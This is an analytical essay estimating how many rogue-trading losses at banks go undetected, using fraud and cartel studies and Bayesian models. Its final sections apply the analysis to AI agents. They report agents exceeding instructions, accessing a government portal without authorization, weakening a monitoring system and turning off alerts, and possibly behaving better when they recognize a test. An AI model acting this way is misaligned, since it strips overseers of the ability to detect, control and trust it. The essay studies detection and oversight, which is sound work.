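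These are counts of schemes that will eventually end in a large loss, and most have not lost that much yet. *UBS fraud*, a Risk.net article, reports that prosecutors charged the UBS trader Kweku Adoboli with a fraud lasting three years. But UBS said the loss came from trading in the last three months. If losses typically exceed the threshold only for the final three months, the number of billion-dollar losses hidden at any moment is about 0.13 × 0.25, or 0.03. An audit of every bank today would then be about ten times as likely to find a future billion-dollar case in its early stages as one that had already lost that much.

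### How delay affects the annual rate

Delay matters most when an analyst dates cases by when they began. Suppose concealment averages 2.5 years and a case that is still hidden has the same chance of surfacing each month. Then 33 percent of cases will have surfaced within one year of starting, 86 percent within five years and 98 percent within ten. If concealment averages five years, the figures are 18, 63 and 86 percent. To correct for the delay, the analyst divides a recent year's count by the relevant percentage. This often doesn't work for the latest years, because the count is zero and dividing it leaves it unchanged.

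The narrow count for 1995 to 2025 includes cases that came to light in those years, whenever they began. It leaves out schemes still running at the end of 2025 but includes those already running at the start of 1995. If the true rate is steady, these two groups are the same size on average, so the count needs little correction, and adding 0.3 to the four billion-dollar cases would bias the rate upwards. The group already running at the start of 1995 was unusually large, since it included both Barings and Daiwa.

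The correction is more useful for interpreting the years since 2012. No loss in the narrow count dates from that period, although Goldman Sachs's 2007 loss became public only in 2012. Because frauds take time to surface, 14 years without a new loss is weaker evidence of a low rate than it would be if detection were immediate. If schemes that began after 2011 stay hidden for an average of 2.5 years, the 14 years are equivalent to about 11.5 years of immediate detection, or about 9.3 years if the average is five. The highest rate of losses above $100 million compatible with no cases then rises from 0.26 a year to 0.32 or 0.40, respectively. A rate of 0.40 is close to the 0.47 a year for losses dated from 1995 to 2011, so the lack of losses since 2012 is less of a sign of improvement than it first appears.

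Delays can also make a calm period look turbulent. Aldasoro and colleagues found that operational losses rose sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, largely because of improper business practices at large banks before the crisis. If the losses are dated by when banks booked them, the misconduct appears to have happened several years later than it did.

A loss can also grow after the bank has found it. ORX's *Understanding how operational risk losses mature* (2026) describes significant operational losses that kept growing for years after banks first reported them. A case first recorded at $80 million could therefore cross the $100 million threshold later, so counts of recent cases above that threshold are more likely to rise than fall. The effect is probably smaller for rogue trading than for lawsuits, because a bank can close most trading positions within days or weeks and then knows most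 of the loss.

These delay calculations assume that every case is eventually found. If a trader hides a loss until the bank closes the desk, and nobody ever examines the false entries, the average time to detection leaves that case out.

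## How many cases were never detected

Nobody appears to have measured what share of rogue traders are never detected. Economists have estimated the equivalent share for false company accounts and for cartels (groups of firms that secretly agree on prices). One prominent estimate is that only a third of corporate frauds are detected. If the same were true of unauthorized trading, the four known bank losses above $1 billion would imply about twelve in total. That is hard to believe for losses of this size, because someone has to pay them in cash, but a similar hidden share is quite plausible for losses of about $100 million.

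### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

To learn how many frauds normally stay hidden, a researcher needs a group of companies in which almost every fraud was exposed. The United States came close to having such a group after October 2001, when the energy company Enron acknowledged an inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Suspicion spread to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of the country's large listed companies. Andersen soon collapsed. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who did not want to inherit a fraud, while journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched the same companies for the next scandal.

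Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other American companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. These frauds had already begun, so the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients could expose them but not deter them.

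Let *F* stand for a company committing fraud. The chance that a company commits fraud and gets caught is

Pr(*F*, caught) = Pr(*F*) × Pr(caught | *F*).

The left side is the rate at which frauds come to light, which anyone can observe. The two terms on the right are unknown, just as λ and *p* are for rogue trading. Dyck and colleagues write the equation once for the former Andersen clients and once for the other companies, and then make two assumptions. They assume that fraud was equally common in both groups before the collapse, so that Pr(*F*) cancels when they divide one equation by the other. They also assume that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, so that Pr(caught | *F*) is 1 for that group. This leaves

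Pr(caught | *F*, others) = Pr(*F*, caught | others) / Pr(*F*, caught | Andersen clients).

The researchers applied the formula to four measures of fraud. They publish the total number of cases and the ratio for each measure, so readers can calculate the number of cases in each group.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
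| Restated accounts, without clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement releases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

The study's preferred estimate is that 0.33 of frauds are detected, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 0.45. That means about two undetected frauds for every detected one. The estimate pools auditor-exposed fraud and restatements, the two kinds of misconduct that a new auditor is most likely to find. Pooling all four measures gives 0.38.

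Two comparisons support the assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups. Dyck and colleagues compared the groups on eight measures of fraud and suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. In 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, frauds again came to light at similar rates in both groups. A court did convict Andersen of obstructing justice, but the conviction did not concern the quality of its audits, and the Supreme Court later overturned it.

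The other assumption is almost certainly false, since no audit finds everything, and it makes the estimated detection probability too high. If the scrutiny exposed only 80 percent of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the true detection probability elsewhere would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.27. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their figure an upper bound. The frauds that the scrutiny missed also help explain why the class-action estimate is higher. Class actions include cases that a new auditor would probably not have discovered, such as that of the auction house Sotheby's, whose shareholders sued because it had not told them that its revenue depended on price fixing. Enron also made investors warier of every company, which would have raised detection in the comparison group above its normal level.

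The 25-month cutoff works in the opposite direction, because a fraud that surfaced in 2005 counts as undetected. If a running fraud has a constant chance of surfacing, one in three over 25 months is about 18 percent a year, and 86 percent of frauds that kept running would surface within ten years. The later comparison, for 2004 to 2006, partly addresses this. If the scrutiny had merely brought discoveries forward, former Andersen clients would have had fewer frauds left to find in those years, and there is no clear sign of that. But two of the three measures in that comparison rest on about 50 cases each, too few to rule out a moderate shortfall. The 0.33 is therefore an upper bound on the chance of detection within about two years, and the chance that a fraud ever comes out could be higher.

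The estimates also differ in stability. The one for auditor-exposed fraud is based on only 21 cases, and it doubles from 0.29 to 0.59 if communications and transport companies are left out. The restatement estimate stays between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region the researchers remove. Removing banks and insurers changes neither estimate much, but neither is a measurement of banks alone.

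Nearly all the class actions ended in settlements, so the frauds remain allegations. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* documents missing cases and late revelation dates in several standard databases, including the SEC releases and a widely used register of class actions. Missing cases don't affect the ratio if they are equally common in both groups. Late dates are a bigger problem because they can move a fraud into or out of the 25-month period.

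Dyck and colleagues conclude that about 10 percent of large American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and that 41 percent misreport their accounts in some way beyond clerical error. Both are far more common than large unauthorized trading losses, so a detection probability taken from this study comes from a very different population.

### Models that estimate fraud and detection together

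Without a natural experiment, researchers have to use a statistical model to separate the chance that a fraud is committed from the chance that it is caught. Wang (2013), in *Corporate Securities Fraud*, developed one for company fraud. A company with no recorded fraud may be honest or may have escaped detection, so the model has a separate equation for each probability. The product of the two probabilities has to match the observed rate of detected fraud.

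To tell the equations apart, the researcher needs something that affects either the chance of an offense or the chance of detection, but not both. That is difficult to find, because people who expect to be caught are less likely to offend. A larger enforcement budget, for example, should expose more frauds and also prevent some. *Illegal insider trading* applies the same kind of model to people who trade on confidential information and finds that recent SEC enforcement deterred them. The number of cases can therefore fall while detection improves.

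The results of such models vary widely. Dyck and colleagues cite one by Zakolyukina (2018), which estimates that 73 percent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that the probability of detection is 0.06. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) analyses 550 firms and estimates that 14 percent of the fraudulent ones, or five or six firms, are missing from the records, with a range of 3 to 28 percent.

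Part of this gap comes from the definition, since mild manipulation of earnings is more common and harder to prove than outright fraud. The assumptions matter too. The 2026 model treats the recorded frauds as a random sample of all frauds, so a skilful offender is as likely to appear in the records as a careless one. This would be a poor assumption for rogue traders, because the known cases are mostly those in which the concealment failed. The model would therefore understate the share of cases that were never detected.

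Detection delays can also give false comfort, because they are known only for frauds that somebody found. This limits both the ORX data and *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025), which reports that regulators declared only 30 percent of the company frauds in its data in the year they happened. Only 2.2 percent took more than eight years, and the longest delay was 16 years.

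### What cartel studies measure

Cartel researchers have published more estimates of detection than anyone else. Most of their estimates for the United States, the European Union and Spain fall between 10 and 23 percent a year. *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) gives the newest estimate, 25 percent a year for Peru, with a range of 18 to 31 percent. Because these are annual rates, they do not show that about four in five cartels are never detected.

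Most of these studies have data only on cartels that an authority has punished. They assume that a cartel has the same chance of ending every year, and calculate that chance from the average duration. The 44 Peruvian cartels lasted 3.5 years on average, which corresponds to a 25 percent chance of ending in any given year. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) used the same method and got 10.7 percent, because the Spanish cartels lasted longer.

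The method can produce odd results. When Galano and García Oré split their data by period, they estimated the yearly chance of detection at 61 percent under Peru's earlier competition law and 17 percent under the later one. The later law made it easier for cartel members to confess in return for leniency, which may have exposed older and more stable cartels. Because the model estimates a lower chance of detection when cartels last longer, the estimate could have fallen even if the authority had not become worse at finding them.

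Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, explain why duration cannot reveal the hidden share. A cartel can end because an authority discovers it or because its members fall out. Let *q* be the yearly chance of discovery and *d* the yearly chance that the cartel ends for either reason. If discovery is equally likely for a cartel that has just collapsed, the share that nobody ever discovers is

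1 − *q*/*d*.

The durations can be used to estimate *d*, which Harrington and Wei put at about 17 percent a year, but not *q*. If *q* is 15 percent, only 12 percent of cartels escape detection, but 71 percent do if it is 5 percent, and 94 percent if it is 1 percent. Harrington and Wei point to a brief in which economists told an American court that over two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected, citing duration studies that give no basis for that number.

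The four rogue trading frauds above $1 billion at banks lasted five years on average, which would translate into an 18 percent chance of ending in any year. This is almost the same as the cartel figure. Like that figure, it gives no information about schemes that ended undiscovered, such as those of traders who recovered their losses and stopped.

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, used capture–recapture instead of cartel durations, relying on firms that the European Commission had caught more than once. He concluded that fewer than a fifth of cartels are discovered, and he regards this as an upper bound because firms that have never been caught are presumably harder to catch. García-Verdugo and colleagues describe his estimates as yearly probabilities, mostly between 10 and 20 percent. The method requires repeat offenders who return to the market, but convicted rogue traders rarely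 get another trading job, so there would be almost no recaptures to count.

Davies and Ormosi estimated that undetected harm from cartels is at least twice as large as detected harm, which means that authorities detect at most a third of the total. This resembles the Andersen result, but it is a share of money, while the Andersen figure is a share of cases.

Cartels are also a poor model for trading losses because a bank that pays for a trader's losses sees the money leave its account. A cartel's victims, such as customers who pay 10 percent too much for cement, may not know they are being overcharged.

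### Asking insiders

Surveys can reveal misconduct that people inside a firm know about and outsiders don't. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey by Dichev and others of 169 chief financial officers, which put the share of companies that manage their earnings to misrepresent performance at 18 percent. Ormosi mentions early surveys of American and European antitrust lawyers, whose answers implied that authorities detect fewer than half of cartels.

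A similar survey of bank risk managers could find absorbed losses, since someone at the bank knows about each of them, but not losses that only the trader knows about. Large losses are also so rare that most respondents would have none to report, even if the true number of bank losses above $100 million since 1995 were 24, three times the public count. The few who knew of one might stay silent for fear that the details would identify the bank, or might report a case that is already public.

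### Why cash matters

A company can falsify its accounts without paying anyone. If it reports $50 million of sales that never happened, it records that an invented customer owes it the money, and it can renew that debt every year. A trader who loses $50 million has to pay the counterparties, through daily margin calls on a futures exchange and through collateral or settlement payments on other contracts.

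The trader must therefore find money as well as hide the loss. The money can come from the bank's own treasury, from customers' assets, as at Daiwa, or from new risks, such as selling options for immediate cash. In each case, the bank has less cash than its recorded profits imply, or its books list assets that don't exist, and a careful enough check will find the gap.

How visible the gap is depends on the speed of the loss as well as its size.

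| Loss | Period | Average per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Iguchi at Daiwa, $1.1bn | 11 years | $0.4m |
| Leeson at Barings, first £200m | About 30 months | £0.3m |
| Leeson at Barings, last £600m or so | 8 weeks | £15m |
| Adoboli at UBS, $2.3bn | 3 months | $36m |
| Hypothetical loss of $100m | 1 year | $0.4m |
| Hypothetical loss of $1bn | 1 year | $4m |

Leeson went undetected for two and a half years while losing about £0.3 million a day, and for eight weeks while losing £15 million a day. Iguchi's slow losses went unnoticed for 11 years. A trader who loses $100 million over a year loses cash at the same daily rate as Iguchi, so the outflow of cash alone may not reveal the losses. Few traders could lose $1 billion that slowly, because those who chase their losses with larger bets usually lose most of the money at the end.

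Cash flows can lead a bank to discover unauthorized trades, but they don't always. Société Générale reportedly paid €2 billion in margin calls in a single day but did not uncover Kerviel's positions until three months later.

The argument is even weaker when senior managers hide the loss, because the need for cash does much less to expose a bank to the public than to expose a trader to the bank. Dyck and colleagues cite Olympus, a Japanese company that spent 20 years hiding a $730 million financial loss from 1990 with bad acquisitions and accounting tricks. The acquisitions alone cost it $300 million, but the people who could have investigated the missing money were the ones covering it up.

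This difference also affects how well the Andersen estimate applies to rogue trading. In most accounting frauds, managers know the truth and deceive outsiders. In rogue trading, the managers are usually the ones deceived, and they have a strong reason to find the loss before it grows. The estimate of 0.33 is therefore a better guide to how often the public learns of losses that managers know about than to how often managers find them. Even for losses that managers know about, it may be too high, because a bank can book the full amount as a bad trading result and not disclose the cause, and that silence is easier to sustain than false accounts.

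Two kinds of unauthorized trading create little or no need for cash. A trader who overvalues a position may owe nothing until it closes, unless the counterparty demands collateral based on its own valuation. A profitable breach brings cash in, as Kerviel's did in 2007, and most such breaches probably stay hidden. The probability of detection across all breaches is therefore likely to be well below 0.33.

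### The corrected rate above $1 billion

The next table divides the narrow count of four bank losses above $1 billion by different values of *p*, the probability that a case becomes public. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from having so few cases and treat *p* as known.

| Share recorded (*p*) | Estimated total | Hidden | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.14 (0.04–0.37) |
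| 75% | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0.17 (0.05–0.44) |
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 0.26 (0.07–0.66) |
| 33% | 12 | 8 | 0.39 (0.11–1.0) |
| 10% | 40 | 36 | 1.3 (0.35–3.3) |

At 33 percent, eight losses above $1 billion are missing from the public record, or one every four years. In each case, the bank must have failed to find the loss, found it and hidden it, or published it but blamed something else.

A bank seems unlikely to miss a billion-dollar loss repeatedly, though it could miss one that builds slowly, as Iguchi's did. One or two such schemes may be running now. But a scheme that ended years ago would have left missing cash or false assets, and someone would have had to keep explaining them through every audit and change of staff since. A bank would also struggle to hide a loss of this size that it knew about, because only a few of the largest banks earn enough for $1 billion to look immaterial.

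The most plausible of the three is that a bank gave a false explanation for the loss. Banks announced enormous losses on mortgages and credit in 2007 and 2008, and a billion-dollar loss from an employee's unauthorized positions could have been hidden among them. The trader, colleagues, lawyers and supervisors would all have had to stay silent, but nobody would have had to falsify the bank's accounts.

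The Basel Committee's 2008 exercise limits how many of these losses the participating banks can have found and labelled correctly. At its exchange rate, $1 billion was €633 million. Most banks supplied three to five years of data, so one such loss would have added between €127 million and €211 million to the yearly total for internal fraud in trading and sales. That total was €145.8 million, so it could include at most one billion-dollar loss, unless the banks concerned had supplied unusually long records. A rate of 0.39 a year would produce two or three cases across the industry between 2002 and 2007, but the public record has none from those years. The exercise provides no evidence that those cases occurred, though it doesn't rule them out, since they could have been undiscovered, mislabelled or at banks that didn't take part.

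The financial crisis was also roughly equivalent to the Andersen collapse, because many banks changed owners or took public money, which gave the new owners and supervisors good reason to examine the books. None of the four cases came to light that way. This is only weak evidence that few losses stayed hidden, because a buyer could have folded an old hidden loss into the crisis write-downs. Overall, the evidence makes one or two hidden billion-dollar losses plausible and eight very unlikely.

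### The corrected rate above $100 million

The same calculation for the eight public cases above $100 million gives less surprising results.

| Share recorded (*p*) | Estimated total | Hidden | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.9 | 0.9 | 0.29 (0.12–0.56) |
| 75% | 10.7 | 2.7 | 0.34 (0.15–0.68) |
| 50% | 16 | 8 | 0.52 (0.22–1.0) |
| 33% | 24 | 16 | 0.78 (0.34–1.5) |
| 10% | 80 | 72 | 2.6 (1.1–5.1) |

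Sixteen hidden losses in 31 years would be about one every two years among all the world's banks. A large bank could absorb a loss of this size within an ordinary quarter's trading results, and Daiwa's subsidiary kept one almost as large secret for eight years while examiners inspected it regularly.

However, four of the eight public cases exceed $1 billion, and a single *p* of 33 percent would multiply those by three as well. It makes more sense to correct the two sizes separately. With 90 percent of the billion-dollar losses recorded and 33 percent of the smaller ones, the total is

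4/0.9 + 4/0.33 ≈ 16.6,

or 0.53 a year. About 48 percent of all cases above $100 million would then be public. If only 10 percent of the smaller losses were recorded, the total would be about 44, or 1.4 a year.

### A Bayesian estimate

The reader has to choose a row in the tables. A Bayesian calculation instead covers all values of *p*. It starts with a prior, which is how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and combines it with the count.

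For losses above $1 billion, the cash argument supports a prior density of 9*p*⁸, which has a mean of 90 percent and a 95 percent interval from 66 to 99.7 percent. For losses above $100 million, much less is known about *p*, so the prior is a wider density of 6*p*(1 − *p*). Its mean is 50 percent, close to the 48 percent above, and its 95 percent interval runs from 9 to 91 percent. Both priors are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

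The true rate λ also needs a prior. One proportional to 1/λ treats a rate between 0.1 and 0.2 as equally likely as one between 1 and 2. Under this prior, the rate of recorded cases, μ = λ*p*, follows a gamma distribution with shape *k*, the number of public cases, and a mean of *k*/31 a year. Dividing μ by *p* gives λ. The count contains no information about *p*, so beliefs about *p* stay the same.

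| Threshold | Range if every case is public | Median with the prior on *p* | 95% range with the prior on *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.035–0.28 a year | 0.13 a year | 0.04–0.33 a year |
| $100 million | 0.11–0.47 a year | 0.51 a year | 0.18–2.9 a year |

Allowing for hidden cases barely changes the estimate for billion-dollar losses. For losses at the $100 million level, it doubles the median estimate and raises the upper end of the range sixfold.

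Under the 9*p*⁸ prior, the calculation also gives a 69 percent chance that no billion-dollar loss is missing from the record and about a 0.1 percent chance that eight or more are. Under the less informative prior, the chance of eight or more rises to 27 percent. An analyst who rejects the cash argument therefore cannot dismiss the eight hidden losses based on the count alone.

The two thresholds differ in where the uncertainty comes from. Above $1 billion, the Poisson interval for four cases spans a factor of about nine from bottom to top, while the plausible values of *p* span a factor of only 1.5. Above $100 million, the interval for eight cases spans a factor of less than five, and the values of *p* span almost ten. On a logarithmic scale, where the two sources simply add, the variance of the estimated rate divides as follows:

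| Threshold | From the small count | From the unknown *p* |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 96% | 4% |
| $100 million | 27% | 73% |

These shares depend on the priors. With the less informative prior, the unknown *p* would account for 56 percent of the variance at $1 billion too.

The most useful new evidence therefore differs by threshold. For billion-dollar losses, a longer record would narrow the range most, and researchers could extend it by searching bank archives from before 1995. For losses above $100 million, a supervisor who counted the cases in its confidential files could narrow the range more than decades of additional newspaper reports would. Knowing *p* exactly would shrink the range at that threshold from a factor of 16 to a factor of about four, while knowing the rate of public cases exactly, but not *p*, would shrink it only to a factor of almost ten.

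## What the hidden share does to estimates for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision. Several writers have compared agents that exceed their instructions with rogue traders. Nobody appears to have published a numerical estimate of AI risk based on rogue trading rates, but gaps in the record of human cases would distort any such estimate. The size and direction of the error would depend on what the analyst was estimating and on how many AI incidents are recorded.

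### Who makes the comparison

McCallum's essay on "Rogue Operator Threat", which O'Reilly Radar republished, makes the most direct comparison between AI agents and traders. McCallum expects companies to give agents broad access and too little oversight, so an agent could do damage for a long time before anyone noticed. Because far more industries will use agents than employ traders, McCallum suggests that agents may cause more problems and put more capital at risk than traders do. The essay gives no frequency for either.

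McCallum's main example is an agent that records nonexistent sales orders until a budget review or an investor's due diligence forces someone to check. This is closer to the false company accounts in the Arthur Andersen study than to a trading loss, because an invented sale loses no cash. Estimates of how often large trading losses become public may therefore be too high for incidents like McCallum's.

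The essay also says that rogue trader scandals all follow the same storyline, in which the trader never wins the money back. This is true only because a trader who recovers the losses and stops, as Leeson could have done in July 1993, never causes a scandal.

McCallum recommends adapting banks' controls to agents, such as by replacing an agent periodically, much as banks make traders take holidays. Replacement may work less well for agents, because a new copy of the same model might continue an earlier copy's work, while a colleague who covers for a trader usually has no reason to continue the trader's scheme. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, ran an evaluation in July 2026 in which some agents used material that an earlier agent had left behind, according to its *Incident Report*.

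The comparison with human traders is older than the essay. Schneier on Security's *AI Decides to Engage in Insider Trading* (2023) describes an experiment in which a trading agent received an illegal tip while under pressure to improve its results. A commentator quoted there called the outcome "a very human form of AI misalignment" and noted that some employees of the hedge fund SAC Capital had given in to similar pressure. Manabat (2026), in *Artificial Insider*, instead stresses that social pressure, conscience and the threat of punishment restrain people but not AI systems. If that difference matters in practice, even a fully corrected human rate would be too low for agents.

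People in finance also see a parallel. Mannix (2026) argues in *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust* that risk managers need a more adversarial approach to generative AI. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expect the risk of rogue agents to help keep them in work for a while, though traders have an interest in believing this.

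Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, objects to calling agents rogue because it makes them look autonomous and so obscures the responsibility of the companies that build them. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that Anthropic's agents had only done what people told them. The objection also affects the count, because an act is unauthorized only if someone had set a limit. AISI acknowledges that it had not specifically told its agents to avoid some of the actions they took. Banks have the same problem when managers know that a trader is over the limit and say nothing.

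Analysts may turn to the record of human traders because AI trading agents have little record yet. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* cites an April 2026 assessment by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which found that the financial system had not yet adopted agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. The committee expected the risks to increase, perhaps rapidly.

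### Carrying the human rate over to agents

Suppose AI agents took over all the work of the world's bank traders and caused large unauthorized losses exactly as often as the people they replaced. This assumption avoids having to choose between counting per agent, per task or per year. If *r*ₕ is the rate of human cases on the public record and *p*ₕ is the share of human cases that reach it, the true rate is *r*ₕ/*p*ₕ. An analyst who uses *r*ₕ as the true rate for agents therefore understates it by a factor of 1/*p*ₕ. The narrow count gives 2.6 bank losses above $100 million per decade. Agents would cause 5.2 per decade if half of all human cases became public, and 7.8 if a third did.

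Forecasting how many of the agents' losses will become public is a different problem. It also requires *p*ₐ, the share of AI cases that reach the record. The expected rate of recorded AI cases is

*r*ₐ = *r*ₕ × *p*ₐ / *p*ₕ.

If half of the human cases became public but 90 percent of the AI cases will, the forecast is 2.6 × 0.9 / 0.5, or about 4.7 public AI cases per decade. If only 10 percent of the AI cases will become public, the forecast falls to 0.5. When the two shares are equal, the errors cancel, and an analyst who copies the human figure forecasts the public cases correctly. If both shares are 50 percent, for example, that forecast is 2.6 public cases, although the agents cause 5.2 in total.

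The next table gives the expected number of public AI cases per decade.

| AI cases that become public | If 33% of human cases did | If 50% did | If 90% did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 33% | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

The agents are exactly as reliable as the traders in every cell. But someone who counted seven public AI cases after ten years would probably conclude that agents were almost three times as dangerous as people, while someone who counted none might conclude they were much safer.

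Agents may of course exceed their authority more or less often than people do. If they cause large losses *k* times as often, the ratio of the two public rates is

*r*ₐ / *r*ₕ = *k* × *p*ₐ / *p*ₕ.

If the public rate of large unauthorized trading losses is twice as high for agents as for people, agents could be causing these losses twice as often, or their losses could just be twice as likely to become public. More years of news reports would not separate the two explanations, as is also true of the human record. An uncorrected estimate can also be right by accident. If half of the human cases are hidden and agents cause these losses half as often as people, the public human rate equals the true rate for agents.

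### Unauthorized acts and very large losses

The public record understates unauthorized acts much more than it does very large losses, because most acts never produce a loss that anyone would publish. The first two rows of the table below use the average recording shares from the Bayesian estimate of undetected human cases. The third row compares the public record with the losses that banks reported in confidence.

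| What the analyst counts | Share on the public record | True cases per public case |
|---|---|---|
| Bank losses above $1 billion | About 90% | 1.1 |
| Bank losses above $100 million | About 50% | 2 |
| Internal fraud losses of €20,000 or more on trading desks | About 1% | About 100 |

The third row compares the roughly 32 trading-desk frauds a year in the Basel Committee's 2008 exercise with one large public case every three years in the same period. The ratio is rough, since the 32 probably include some thefts but leave out undiscovered frauds and profitable breaches.

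Most published AI incidents are unauthorized acts that caused little or no known financial loss. OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). So comparing that number with the eight public bank losses cannot show whether agents break rules more often than traders. A fairer comparison would be with the number of times a bank caught a trader over a limit, as Kerviel's manager did in July 2005, but nobody publishes that number.

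### Whether agents are easier to observe

Companies can keep a complete log of an agent's actions, which no bank has for a trader, and search it months later. They can also run the same agent on the same task hundreds of times to see how often it exceeds its instructions. Banks can't repeat a trader's decisions this way, so nobody can measure how likely Leeson was to open the account in Singapore in 1992.

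The known incidents give some support to this view. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, listed 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions as of its June 2026 update. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. OpenAI has since reported that its agents weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

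METR's finding also depends on which incidents the catalogue includes. If an agent had erased its traces, METR probably would not have heard of it. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

A log does not reveal anything until someone reads it. The share of AI incidents that become public is roughly

*p*ₐ = logged × reviewed × recognized × published,

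where each term is the share of cases that pass that step after passing the earlier ones. Suppose a company logs every run, reviews 20 percent of them, recognizes 80 percent of the incidents in those it reviews and publishes half of what it recognizes. Only 8 percent of its incidents become public, although its logs are complete.

Review is expensive at the scale on which agents work. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day, a rate of more than $180 million a year, to review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. The company used its own AI models to help, which is probably unavoidable at that volume but adds another source of error. In one of the June cases on OpenAI's page, the task's automated grader had not consistently marked the behavior as a problem, according to Forlini.

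People outside an AI company usually cannot search its logs. When an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal, the agency responsible for the portal did not notice. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed about it. A bank's counterparties, by contrast, keep their own records of its trades and demand cash when it owes them money.

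Agents may also be harder to investigate than people. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that agents will be harder to find than human insiders because nobody yet knows what early signs to look for. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) noted that specialists in vetting and monitoring staff were mostly not thinking about AI, and that AI experts were mostly not thinking about insider risk. The disclosures of 2026 have changed that for AI experts at the largest developers, but an ordinary company that uses agents may have neither kind of expert.

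Repeated tests help only if an agent behaves in a test as it does at work. Suppose an agent exceeds its instructions in 1 percent of ordinary runs, but recognizes half of its test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tests will show a rate of 0.5 percent, however many times the company repeats them. Tests could also overstate the rate if an agent mistakes a real system for part of a game. AISI could not establish how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, and described the evidence as mixed.

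Agents are probably easier to observe than traders when one organization holds all the logs, reviews them and has a reason to publish. If any of these conditions is missing, *p*ₐ could easily be lower than *p*ₕ, particularly for incidents in which nobody loses money.

### Delays in the AI record

The Australian case shows how long it can take even the affected organization to learn of an incident. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the agent's first access to the portal to 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, 55 days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company emailed the agency on 10 September, 29 days after that. An analyst counting incidents from public sources that summer would have missed this one.

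For someone counting cases at the time, OpenAI's delay in contacting those affected had the same effect as Daiwa's eight weeks of silence towards the Federal Reserve. The motives appear to have been different, since Daiwa's managers were hiding the loss, whereas Kwon said OpenAI wanted to establish more of the facts first.

Other AI incidents also became public months after they happened. The Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, although the evaluations dated back to April. Most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's page happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

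| Incident | When it happened | When the organization knew | When it told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, file uploads | October 2025 and January 2026 | Not stated | 16 September 2026 |
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April 2026 | Not stated | 30 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Australian portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| OpenAI, unauthorized payment | 26 June 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
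| AISI, July evaluation | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | By 7 August 2026 |

Sources differ even on the dates. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest of OpenAI's incidents to October, while Forlini dates the earliest incident on the whole page to January. The file uploads took place in both months, so one source may be dating that case by its start and the other by its end.

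These delays make recent counts provisional. OpenAI published six incident reports on 16 September, and its page had 19 a month later. Since most of the 19 cover incidents from May or June, an estimate for those months made in mid-September would have been much too low. Information Age reports that OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organizations about incidents. This makes the page a doubtful measure of the total, though it doesn't prove that dozens of incidents are missing, because one incident can affect several organizations.

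OpenAI took 55 days to find the portal incident, while banks in the ORX data took an average of 299 days to discover an internal fraud. The two figures are hard to compare because agents have done this kind of work for only a few years, so their record cannot yet include a delay as long as Daiwa's 12 years. Delays known in 2026 will therefore tend to be short even if some current incidents stay hidden for a decade.

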